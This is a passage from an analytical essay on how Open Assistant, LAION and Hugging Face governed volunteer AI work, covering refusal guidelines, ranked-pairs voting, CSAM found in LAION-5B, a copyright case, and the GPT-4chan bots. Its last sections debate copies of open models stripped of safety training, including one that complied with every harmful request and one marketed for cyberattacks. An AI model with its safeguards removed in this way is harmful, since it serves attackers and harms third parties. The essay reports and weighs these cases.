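The rule did reduce a risk the organizers wanted to avoid, that a model trained on many refusals would decline harmless questions just because they contained alarming words. They could have reduced both problems by collecting a small, separate set of harmful requests and having volunteers write and rank refusals to them.

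Some safety work took place outside the guidelines. In March 2023 one contributor added data for training separate safety models (ES, 2023, *Reddit confessions dataset*). Each example came with a confidence score, so developers could keep only those above a threshold they chose. This gave the contributor, and whoever set the threshold, some influence over what the safety models would treat as dangerous.

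Open Assistant also trained some of the chatbots on text that its volunteers did not write. In one chatbot's training data, the volunteers' conversations supplied 29,899 of 88,407 examples, or about a third. Another 16,963 came from Vicuna, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The project had banned volunteers from copying ChatGPT's answers, but it added thousands of them itself. If those answers included refusals, the chatbot was partly learning OpenAI's rules about what to refuse.

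### Who could change the guidelines

The published guidelines are unsigned. Volunteers could rate each rule in an online survey, comment on GitHub or submit a pull request, a proposed edit that the project could accept or reject. Kilcher and colleagues do not report how volunteers rated the guidelines or whether the ratings changed anything.

LAION gave contributors a general procedure for changing files in the project's repository. Coordinators assigned the tasks. Anyone proposing a change had to address any comments reviewers considered blocking and then get approval from one reviewer responsible for that part of the project.

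This partly resembles consensus, because the proposer had to address serious objections. But only people who followed the repository would have known there was a proposal to object to. A little over 200 people contributed to the repository, mostly on other things, while more than 13,500 wrote and judged messages on the website.

Reviews could also be very quick. In *Process #8*, an outside contributor says the team accepted a change to the website almost immediately after one correction. The contributor was pleased to see it live but would have liked more discussion, and guessed that the people in charge were busy. A change to the guidelines might have received more attention, but the project generally favored speed. One of LAION's listed principles was to get a first version out fast, "while we still have momentum." Developers talked mostly on Discord, so any arguments about the guidelines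 probably took place there.

### How the rankings became one order

When a message had more than one reply, volunteers ranked them. Under the guidelines, they were to put accuracy and helpfulness first, penalize replies without adequate warnings, and rank an admission of not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above a wrong one.

The guidelines also told volunteers not to rank replies by their personal beliefs. If the user asked for an opinion and the reply broke no rule, it did not matter whether the ranker agreed with it. Volunteers therefore voted on which reply best followed rules that other people had written, rather than on what values the assistant should have.

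This instruction was reasonable for a group that nobody had chosen to represent the public, and it probably made the rankings more consistent. But Kilcher and colleagues justify merging several people's rankings by saying that human preferences vary widely, which is an odd reason if the rankers were supposed to ignore many of their preferences. The rankers did keep some discretion, for instance over whether a warning was adequate.

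To merge the rankings, the team used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many people prefer one to the other.
2. List the winning preferences, starting with those that have the most votes.
3. Accept them in that order, but skip any that would create a cycle with those already accepted.
4. Put the reply that no other reply beats at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

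Kilcher and colleagues give an example in which two people rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. All three people prefer both A and B to C, so the method accepts those preferences first. It then accepts A over B, which has two votes. These preferences don't form a cycle, so the final order is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs can produce quite different results from simpler methods. In the imaginary home-repair vote on the lock question, the answer giving full instructions got the most first places, four out of nine. Ranked pairs would instead choose the answer asking whose door it is, which beats full instructions by 5 votes to 4 and refusing by 6 to 3. Refusing would also beat full instructions by 5 to 4, so ranked pairs would place full instructions last.

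A cycle occurs when majorities contradict one another. Suppose seven people rank three replies. Three people rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Most prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

| Preference | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5–2 | Accepted |
| B over C | 5–2 | Accepted |
| C over A | 4–3 | Skipped, because it would complete the cycle |

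Four of the seven people prefer C to A, but the final order is still A, B, C because that majority is the smallest of the three.

This solution does not work with three rankers, the number Open Assistant normally required. If one person ranks the replies A, B, C, another B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. All three preferences are equally strong, so there is no reason to skip one rather than another.

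Any cycle that three people can produce by ranking three replies is also a tie, because every majority in it must be two to one. If all three people preferred A to B, a cycle would still require at least two of them to prefer B to C and at least two to prefer C to A. At least one person would then hold both of those preferences and so rank B above A, which contradicts the assumption.

Kilcher and colleagues do not explain how they broke such ties, though they may have been rare. The settings they list allow at most two replies to each message. Two replies cannot form a cycle, so the one that at least two of the three rankers prefer wins. Earlier settings may have allowed more replies, and a single majority choice between two replies would not have been enough to rank them all.

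The team used the merged rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. The team then trained some of the chatbots to write replies that the reward model scored highly. The reward model learned only from the merged rankings, so a reply that won by 2 to 1 counted as much as one that everybody preferred. If one ranker in three thought an answer needed a stronger warning, that objection did not affect the training.

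The rankings may not have changed the chatbots' behavior much. Training with the reward model raised some test scores and lowered others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model was used to judge replies written by a chatbot. The team also used the rankings more directly, by training one model only on the conversations that volunteers had ranked highest.

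### Who took part

Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1 percent of the volunteers who answered their survey identified as male, and that the respondents' median age was 26. The team announced the survey on Discord and received 270 answers, equal to about 2 percent of the volunteers, so it is only slightly better evidence than BigScience's tiny closing survey. The organizers acknowledge that it favored people who were active on Discord at the time.

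More than 95 percent of survey respondents were glad they had contributed, and 41 percent had never worked on a community project before. About 41 percent found the tasks repetitive. People who found the tasks unbearable had probably left before the survey.

A small number of people contributed a large share of the dataset. Three rankers had an equal say on any one message, but someone who ranked replies every evening had far more influence over the dataset than someone who tried it once. Kilcher and colleagues admit that this probably gave too much weight to the values and interests of the most active volunteers.

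Speakers of any language could join, but publicity also affected who took part. English and Spanish dominated the dataset, and the organizers attribute the large amount of Spanish to well-known people in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community, such as Carlos Santana, promoting the website.

The organizers tried once to find out whether the volunteers' politics had affected a model. They gave it some of the political questionnaires that a researcher had previously given ChatGPT, asked each question several times and took the most common answer. The model's answers seemed more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's, possibly because the guidelines called for at least two viewpoints. But the team did not report how the model answered before fine-tuning, so its answers may already have been balanced then. Kilcher and colleagues call the results very preliminary.

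### Releasing models built on LLaMA

The team released the dataset and its first chatbots on April 15, 2023. Stanley (2023), a volunteer who had spent four months on the project, announced models built on EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's LLaMA. The Pythia versions had an Apache 2.0 license, which, unlike the licenses for BLOOM and StarCoder, doesn't list banned uses. Anyone could fine-tune these models to refuse less, as people later did with many other open models.

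Kilcher (2023) announced the release in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*, calling the models very powerful and inviting everyone to try them. In the paper, the organizers were far more cautious, recommending the models only for academic research because they might behave unsafely. The Apache 2.0 license did not require users to follow this advice.

Meta's license for LLaMA banned commercial use and did not allow the project to distribute models made from LLaMA's weights. Hahn wrote in *OpenAssistant*, a report on the release, that the team had not yet published its LLaMA-based models because of the license.

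The team worked around this by publishing what it called XOR weights. XOR compares two files bit by bit and records where they differ. The result is useless by itself, but somebody who already has LLaMA's weights can combine the two and recover Open Assistant's model. In its instructions, the team also passed on reports that another model might work for people who could not get the original weights from Meta, though it offered no support for this.

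The XOR workaround kept the project from handing out Meta's weights, but Meta's license still determined who could properly use some of Open Assistant's best models. According to LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each model had the license of the model it was built on, while the volunteers' conversations had an Apache 2.0 license. People who disliked Meta's terms could therefore use the conversations to train a different model. The team did this too, and later released versions built on Llama 2 and on Falcon, another open model. These versions did not need the XOR workaround.

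The scores are now mainly of historical interest. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the best Open Assistant model in the paper scored 0.20, compared with 0.72 for the model then behind ChatGPT. A version built on Falcon scored 1,192 in a contest judged by a language model, ahead of ChatGPT's 1,110. Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on their data consistently outperformed the original models, but on one group of standard tests the Pythia version scored slightly lower than the original, 60.28 compared with 60.33.

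### How the project ended

On October 24, 2023, Kilcher announced in a video that Open Assistant was finished. Willison summarizes the reasons in *OpenAssistant is Completed*. The project had achieved something useful, since other teams had used its dataset to train their models, but running the servers and the moderation team took more work than the organizers could justify. The chatbot's free website also closed.

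The lack of news had already frustrated some followers. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a thread in the project's repository, JuliaBonita accused the founders of promising a revolution and then going silent. JuliaBonita considered the lack of money secondary, arguing that people support leaders who explain what is going wrong and what they plan to do about it.

A volunteer objected to the tone. He wrote that funding such a project was hard and that nearly everyone involved had a job and a life outside the project. He agreed that communication had been poor but pointed out that Kilcher had posted an update on Discord on September 28. JuliaBonita replied that probably fewer than 1 percent of the people who cared about Open Assistant were on Discord, and that important news belonged on the project's homepage. That figure is a guess, but the complaint was fair, especially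 since the project had recruited thousands of volunteers through a public website.

Someone from the project then explained that all the founders had other commitments and too few qualified volunteers were available to take over. Anyone who wanted to revive the project could get in touch on Discord. None of the accounts mentions a vote on whether to close, but a vote would probably have achieved little if nobody was available to do the work.

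Another commenter pointed out that free weights were little help to people without expensive hardware. The commenter's graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory, more than most people's, but they thought they would need at least 24. People in this position could no longer use the assistant once the website closed. The project had hoped to make a model that could run on a single high-end home graphics card, but LAION says that even its smallest models were hard to run on ordinary consumer hardware.

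The volunteers' writing has outlasted the project. The team published a final version of the conversations, called oasst2. In December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* still listed the earlier dataset, the Pythia model and the training code as available. The repository last changed in August 2024, according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues*. People who disagree with a guideline can still edit the data and train their own model, but no team remains to accept changes to the guidelines.

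## LAION: unsafe images and the withdrawal of a dataset

Before it hosted Open Assistant, the Hamburg nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) was best known for its lists of images. It published the biggest, LAION-5B, in March 2022. Each of the 5.85 billion entries contained the web address of an image, a caption and a few scores. The images stayed on the websites where LAION had found them, so people who wanted to train a model on them had to download them. LAION offered free software that could download the whole collection in a week on ten machines.

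LAION wrote the fullest accounts of how it built and cleaned the dataset. Outside researchers, journalists and judges wrote much of the rest, so this dispute has a better independent record than most.

### Tag the images, keep the links

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, to measure how well each image matched its text. The measure, called cosine similarity, is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction, and 1 is a perfect match. The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which left almost 6 billion of the original 50 billion images.

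Viewing the remaining images at one per second, day and night, would take a person about 185 years, so the team used software to look for unsafe ones too. A small classifier used CLIP's numerical representation of each image to score, from 0 to 1, how likely it was to be pornographic or sexualized. In a test, an earlier version caught 96 percent of the explicit images and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the harmless ones. About 3 percent of LAION-5B, or some 175 million images, received the "not safe for work" tag. Another tool, Q16, looked for content such as violence and racism, though it could also flag Halloween costumes.

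LAION again used CLIP to try to remove illegal images, but it kept and tagged images that were merely offensive. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that researchers who study how to clean datasets need bad examples, and that users can decide what to leave out depending on their task. They added that cultures disagree about what is inappropriate.

The paper lists 16 authors and describes the work as taking place on LAION's open Discord server. It mentions no vote on the tagging policy, and LAION also used private threads, so it is unclear who decided the policy. Outside LAION, the University of Washington said the project did not need an ethics review because the data was public, and reviewers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, saw no serious ethical issues.

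Schuhmann and colleagues strongly advised people to use LAION-5B only for academic research and never to put a model trained on the uncurated data into a product. But they released the dataset under a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use. Stability AI, one of LAION's two sponsors, trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. The team was also inconsistent about how reliable the tags were. It warned users in the main text not to rely on them to make a truly safe subset, but wrote in an appendix that they filtered out almost all unsafe results and should give confidence to people training image generators.

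### Early warnings

Critics had warned about LAION's data before LAION-5B existed. About two months after LAION announced LAION-400M, a list of 400 million image-text pairs, Birhane and two colleagues examined it in *Multimodal datasets* (2021). They found images and captions depicting rape, along with pornography, racist slurs and malign stereotypes.

Schuhmann and colleagues accepted much of this criticism, agreeing that models trained on such data without further cleaning could reinforce stereotypes about marginalized people. They improved the tagging, then published a list more than 14 times as long as the one criticized. They also argued that the critics had shown why open data was useful, since outsiders could search LAION's datasets but not OpenAI's.

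This reply was defensible for offensive images but not for illegal ones, which no user has a right to keep. LAION agreed in principle, but it relied on its filters to find illegal images, and its leaders knew that some might get through. 404 Media reports that the leaders discussed the possibility that the project would pick up images of child sexual abuse in public chats on LAION's Discord server. The AI Incident Database also carries the article.

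### What Stanford found

In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported that a search of LAION-5B had found child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

Researchers can check for such images without looking at them by using hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from files. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes for images their staff have already identified as abuse, and a researcher can check a new file's hash against these lists. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records roughly what the picture looks like, so it can also match a shrunk or compressed copy. The Stanford team used both kinds and also analyzed the images themselves, according to a 404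 Media report that McHale (2023) quotes in *AI from Google, Stable Diffusion and others poisoned by CSAM*.

Thiel confirmed 1,008 working links to images that were abuse or likely abuse. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) also put the total at more than 1,000. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions "hundreds of known images," perhaps because some of the images were not yet on any list of known images. The number of suspected images was probably much higher. Thiel later gave LAION 3,114 hashes, 1,714 of which matched entries in the dataset.

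About one in 5.8 million of the links in the dataset were confirmed cases. Each of these images records a crime against a child, and Axios points out that even a small number may be enough for a model to produce many realistic new ones.

LAION's own classifier had flagged nearly all of the abuse images as sexual. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) reports that the overwhelming majority of those it later identified scored above 0.99, meaning they were rated almost certainly sexual. LAION puts the lowest score at 0.95, though its log also mentions 92 of Thiel's images that scored lower. If LAION had deleted everything above 0.95 in 2022, it would have removed most of the known abuse images and lost at most about 3 percent of the dataset. It kept them because its policy was to tag sexual images rather than delete them, and its separate filter for illegal images had missed these.

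### The withdrawal

LAION says it heard about the report from Bloomberg a day before publication. It took down its datasets on December 19, 2023, and urged people who had copies to delete them or remove the suspect links. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and invited the Stanford researchers to join its community. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required such material to be deleted immediately. LAION mentions no consultation with its volunteers, who had little to decide.

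LAION later complained that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months and told the press first. People who find a security flaw usually warn the software's maker before anyone else, and LAION was right that an earlier warning would have let it take the list down sooner. But an earlier warning could have done little about the copies people already had. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

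The Stanford report also recommended that people stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B "where feasible," but LAION had no control over those models. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the following summer.

### The cleaned version

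LAION published a cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had worked with Thiel and two child-protection organizations, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which together supplied about 16 million hashes.

LAION could compare these with its own data without opening any links because it had already computed a hash for every image. It had done so after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied in 2023 how an attacker might poison a dataset, for example by replacing the images behind its links. The hashes were meant to let users detect such swaps.

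The Canadian hashes matched 1,129 links, the British ones 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These figures add up to more than the 2,236 links LAION removed in total, presumably because the lists overlapped. The total included Stanford's 1,008 links. LAION thinks most of the other 1,228 were dead, since child-protection groups work to get known images taken offline.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says it "clearly refutes" claims that there were many thousands. The number doesn't rule that out, because a hash list covers only images that somebody has already identified, and the hashes LAION used find only exact copies. The British and Canadian matches cover at most 1,147 links between them, so at least 1,089 of the 2,236, nearly half, came from Thiel's list alone, which suggests that these limits matter.

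LAION also removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the images might reveal private information about children, although it could confirm this for only some of the links.

The new dataset comes in two versions. For the first, LAION deleted images that scored above 0.95 if their captions also contained suspicious keywords, which child-protection organizations had recommended. This removed 65 million images, or 1.1 percent. For the second, it deleted everything above 0.45, about 3 percent, to remove most sexual content. LAION gives the new total as 5.5 billion pairs, about 300 million fewer than before, and doesn't explain why the drop is larger than these deletions.

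LAION partly reversed its original policy. It still lets users choose between two levels of filtering, but it now deletes the most suspicious images for everybody and applies the stricter threshold to all datasets it derives from this one.

LAION also gave people a way to clean old copies of the dataset. Users can compare their copy with the new version and delete every link that is missing from the new one. The missing links include millions of harmless ones, so the comparison does not single out the 2,236 bad links. A list of only those links would have guided anyone looking for abuse images.

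### What volunteers could not check

LAION could not have had people look through the suspicious images. There were far too many, and in most countries it is illegal to possess images of child abuse, even for someone trying to remove them from a dataset. Volunteers also could not legally collect examples to train a classifier that distinguishes child abuse from adult pornography. Some volunteers may have unknowingly broken the law, since Schuhmann and colleagues thank members of the Discord server for collecting and processing images on their private computers.

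LAION therefore needed organizations with the legal authority and trained staff to identify these images. It could have sought their help before publishing, but doesn't say whether it tried. By December 2023 it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, but that partnership alone would not have been enough, since the foundation's hashes matched only 18 links. LAION had no arrangement with the Canadian center until after the withdrawal. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web first get hash lists from such organizations.

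### Why openness worked both ways

LAION argues that open datasets are safest because anyone can inspect and improve them. The Stanford study is good evidence that openness allows inspection. Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, while companies that keep their training data secret may have the same images without any outsider finding out.

But openness also let people download the images for nearly two years before Thiel's report. Outsiders had warned about LAION's data in 2021, but the public search tool did not lead anyone to fix this particular problem before LAION-5B came out. Thiel thought a scrape of the whole internet should have been kept within a research operation, and not released openly without much more rigorous checks.

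LAION could have given vetted researchers access without offering the list to everyone, as BigScience did with parts of its dataset. It has since moved in that direction by requiring people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This requirement would not have kept out someone like Thiel, though it might exclude hobbyists. It is also a fairly weak barrier, because the dataset's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone who gets a copy pass it on.

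LAION continued to produce large open datasets after the episode. LAION's *News & releases* lists a collection of 13 million hours of video and a separate audio collection.

### A photographer goes to court

Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin, sued LAION to stop it from using one of his photographs. In the second half of 2021, LAION had downloaded a preview of the photograph from a picture agency's website to check whether the image matched its caption. The website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like."

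LAION had argued that it followed each website's robots.txt file, and that people therefore consented to the collection. It also offered a form for removing links. Neither addressed Kneschke's objection that LAION had already copied his picture without permission.

The photographer lost his case against LAION in Hamburg's regional court on September 27, 2024, and again in its higher regional court on December 10, 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, the higher court agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without consent but found that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed it.

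The first exception covers text and data mining, meaning automated analysis to extract information. The judges held that checking a picture against its caption counted as such analysis, regardless of what anyone later did with the dataset. Owners can opt out, but only in machine-readable form, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret the agency's plain-language ban. The second exception covers noncommercial scientific research. LAION qualified even though companies also use its data, because the judges considered such use a normal result of making the data open to all.

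The opt-out ruling is hard on photographers. Anyone who read the agency's terms would have understood them immediately, and few people in 2021 could have known what else to write. But the ruling also gives dataset makers a rule they can apply to billions of pages, which volunteers could not read one by one.

The higher court allowed a further appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on September 3, 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, the presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said the open question was whether the law excused it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analyzing large amounts of data, while LAION had compared one image with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining. Kneschke's argument seems weak, since LAION made the same comparison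 billions of times.

The judges may first have to put questions to the European Court of Justice, because the German rules come from a European directive. In November 2026 an adviser to that court gave an opinion in another case, against Google. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the adviser thought the data-mining exception usually permits AI training, provided developers do not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The opinion is not binding, but the court often follows its advisers.

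The Federal Court is due to rule on December 17, 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Until then, the Hamburg ruling of December 2025 is the latest in the case. LAION's volunteers have no vote on the outcome. Kneschke can get a binding answer without the project's agreement, unlike the programmers who complained to BigCode.

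## Hugging Face: a disputed model and copies that refuse less

Few people who object to an AI model sue its makers, as Kneschke did. Most complain to the maker or to the website that hosts the model. For open models, that is usually Hugging Face, the company that lent staff to BigScience. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said the site hosts more than 3 million models and promised to keep it open to every model builder.

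Hugging Face can remove a model from its own site, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it somewhere else. The company faced this problem in 2022, in a dispute held largely in public threads. Its staff also debated the case internally, and outsiders know only what the staff chose to report of that debate.

### A model trained on 4chan

On June 3, 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who later co-founded Open Assistant, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where users often express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then used the model to run bots that posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days. Andrey Kurenkov published a detailed chronology in The Gradient (2022), in which he criticized the project but also quoted its defenders.

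Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. KCramer opened a public discussion titled *Decision to Post* on the model's page. KCramer accepted that someone might train and test such a model, but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected to the free download. Oakden-Rayner wrote that in medicine, people who want sensitive data often have to register, describe their research and sign an agreement. One database also requires a course in research ethics.

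Kilcher replied by asking for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but GPT-J, or a list of swear words, did not. He also said on Twitter that he had not released the code for his bots and that most websites would block them anyway.

GPT-J could already produce hateful text, as he said, but GPT-4chan did so with very little prompting. One commenter prompted the browser version with harmless tweets four times and got offensive or conspiratorial text three times. A finished model also saves a would-be harasser the work of training one. Kurenkov thought it absurd to demand proof of harm within days of release, and Kilcher's own bots had already shown how someone could use the model.

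Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but initially defended access to the model. He thought researchers could use it to study 4chan posts, which were already in some models' training data, and perhaps learn to remove them. He also said it had beaten GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

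The test result was a poor reason to keep the model. The Gradient points out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Fine-tuning may have removed some misconceptions from GPT-4chan and made its answers more random. The argument about studying hateful text was better, but it supported giving the model only to researchers.

Speaking up in public also had a cost. Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and other hateful messages after the exchange, which Kilcher condemned.

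### From a warning to a block

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023). Its terms of service let it remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern.

Delangue first announced that the model could stay if its page and the video warned about its problems and visitors could no longer run it in their browsers. A commenter called smurtis replied that the greater danger came from people who downloaded the model and automated it. Smurtis suggested disabling access until the company finished a planned "gating" feature, which would make people meet conditions before they could download a model. Fortune (2022) quotes Delangue's announcement on June 7 that his engineers had rushed out a first version of the feature.

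Soon afterward, Hugging Face stopped downloads altogether. Posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher asked what he could do to restore them. He said he would accept any conditions, or the model's removal from the site, but he wanted readers to see that the conditions came from the company. He argued against banning all experiments on people and against defining misuse by other websites' rules.

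A staff member said the company had tried to agree on changes with Kilcher but had run out of time. It then decided that the danger of spreading racist, sexist and similar content outweighed the case for open research. Later the company blocked the model indefinitely because it could not find a license or gate that would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes."

No license or gate can ensure that, since people can lie about their plans. The BLOOM license, which BigScience had published weeks earlier, couldn't ensure it either. If Hugging Face had applied this standard consistently, it would have removed GPT-J too. The company could have argued more convincingly that GPT-4chan was unusually easy to misuse and offered researchers fairly little.

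People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher asked whether he could link to a copy from the model's page, and staff said no. Staff left the discussion online. One of them also said that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and regretted not asking him to wait.

The critics changed the company's decision within days, without a vote or formal complaint. But staff made every decision, and those decisions applied only to the company's own site. Kilcher could not make Hugging Face distribute his model, though others could still distribute it despite the critics' objections.

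On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated an open letter condemning Kilcher's use of the model. They acknowledged that there could be good reasons to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but called the deceptive posting clearly irresponsible. By July 5 the letter had 360 signatures, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's. It was meant to establish a norm but wasn't binding. Thousands of volunteers still joined Open Assistant within months.

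### The rules Hugging Face wrote afterward

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022. It contained guidelines for comments, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a list of restricted content that also covered models. The list included harassing material, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and malicious code.

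Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that staff from several teams wrote the new rules. The company invited comments and promised to intervene in disputes between users "only when necessary." Users can report a model. If the community flags it as high risk, staff can make it less visible, ask its owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access, according to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

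These options are better than the improvised ones of 2022, but Hugging Face still has wide discretion. Its policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, also lets it moderate content outside the listed categories.

The policy also covers violations of a model's license, so whoever writes the license can influence what the site removes. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently made a synthetic version of Xi Jinping's voice sing. Gorwa and Veale report that staff cited the license of the underlying software, which prohibited "religious and political activities." The company published the takedown request with parts blacked out, so it is unclear who sent it. Satire of a head of state is legitimate in many countries, and an obscure license term is a weak reason to remove it.

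Hugging Face did not extend its block on GPT-4chan to every model trained on 4chan posts. By early 2025 it hosted another, v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, under a permissive license. Staff may have approved of it, or nobody may have reported it.

### The case for copies that refuse less

GPT-J did not refuse requests, but most later chatbots refuse some. Many people have published copies of open models altered to refuse far fewer requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored."

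People who defend these copies mainly cite user choice. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that makes them, calls a model's safety training "censorship" and says that removing it just turns the model into "an answering machine." A commenter on GPT-4chan had similarly compared a model to a knife, which can hurt or protect people depending on who holds it.

Cultural difference is another argument for changing what a model refuses. A model's refusals reflect the laws and manners of the people who trained it, and users elsewhere may reasonably want different ones. For instance, the license of Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, forbids users to break Chinese law, and a journalist in another country would have little reason to want a chatbot that followed the same rule. But this argument doesn't support a copy that refuses almost nothing, since such a copy doesn't reflect any particular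 culture's standards.

Altered copies also have uses in research. 何 (2026) summarizes the same reporting in Chinese in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* and adds Weidmann's claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert who worries about the copies, agrees that they help professionals investigate weaknesses in software. An ordinary chatbot may refuse to help a security team test its own network. Weidmann's claim about demand is harder to assess, because a download count doesn't show what people wanted a model for.

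### The case against them

The argument from user choice works best when only the user is at risk. Even Open Assistant, which preferred warnings to refusals, banned replies that encouraged violations of other people's rights. Many of the altered copies refuse less whether a request puts only the user at risk or other people too.

The possible harm to people other than the user has grown as open models have improved. Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In a separate test, a copy without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

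Stokel-Walker acknowledges that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but Woodward sees a difference between that and offering the altered model to everybody. The same reasoning supports the block on GPT-4chan, because the block made the model harder to find even though copies survived.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into computers, and in early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up the same uploader's other models, which had vaguer labels, and some models by other people that openly advertised the same purpose. The company did not explain why it left these up. If it judges models mainly by their stated purpose, uploaders can avoid removal by saying less about what a model is for.

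Image tools provide clearer evidence of harm to third parties. Hugging Face lets people run small web applications called Spaces on its site. In a letter for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cites tests by AI Forensics, a watchdog group. Seven of the nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces it tested readily edited a photograph of a woman to undress her. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces without advertising them for sexual content, and 73 percent of the requests were sexual. More than 80 percent of those were to undress or sexualize a person, and nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

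These Spaces show what can happen when nobody checks requests, though they differ from chatbots altered to refuse less. Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards and reportedly said it lacked the technical means to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. It can still shut down a Space, which gives it far more control than it has over a downloaded model.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for an altered copy. The original developer can say that its own version refused, and the person who changed it may use a pseudonym and blame the user. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told reporters that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make such copies possible, said he felt "a bit torn." He wants researchers to look for ways to customize a model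 without removing all its safeguards. That would also answer the argument about culture better than removing nearly every refusal.

### Do lasting communities form around models?

An altered copy could in principle attract a community that agreed on its own rules. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) studied whether this happens on Hugging Face. The researchers collected data on 1,122,334 models by 247,838 authors, from May 2022 to December 2024, along with every public comment and proposed change.

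Only 8.5 percent of the models had any discussion. On average, activity on a model lasted about 43 days and involved about two people. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, discussion fell steeply in the first 50 days or so.

The largest groups tended to shrink most consistently. Choksi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for a series that always rises to −1 for one that always falls. Groups of more than 100 people generally scored below −0.3. This is partly expected, since a model that attracts many people on release has more of them to lose, but the researchers note that popular software projects usually last longer than unpopular ones.

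People did not leave the site, where total commenting grew enormously over the period. They moved on to newer models. For example, users of MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own computers, gathered around each new release and soon left it for the next. Choksi and colleagues call such communities "nomadic." They also looked closely at a few models with more persistent discussion, and found that the people who owned them made nearly all the rules:

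- Meta required people to accept its license and share personal details before downloading Llama 3. Many complained that Meta had rejected them without explanation, and some pointed others to copies that users had uploaded again.
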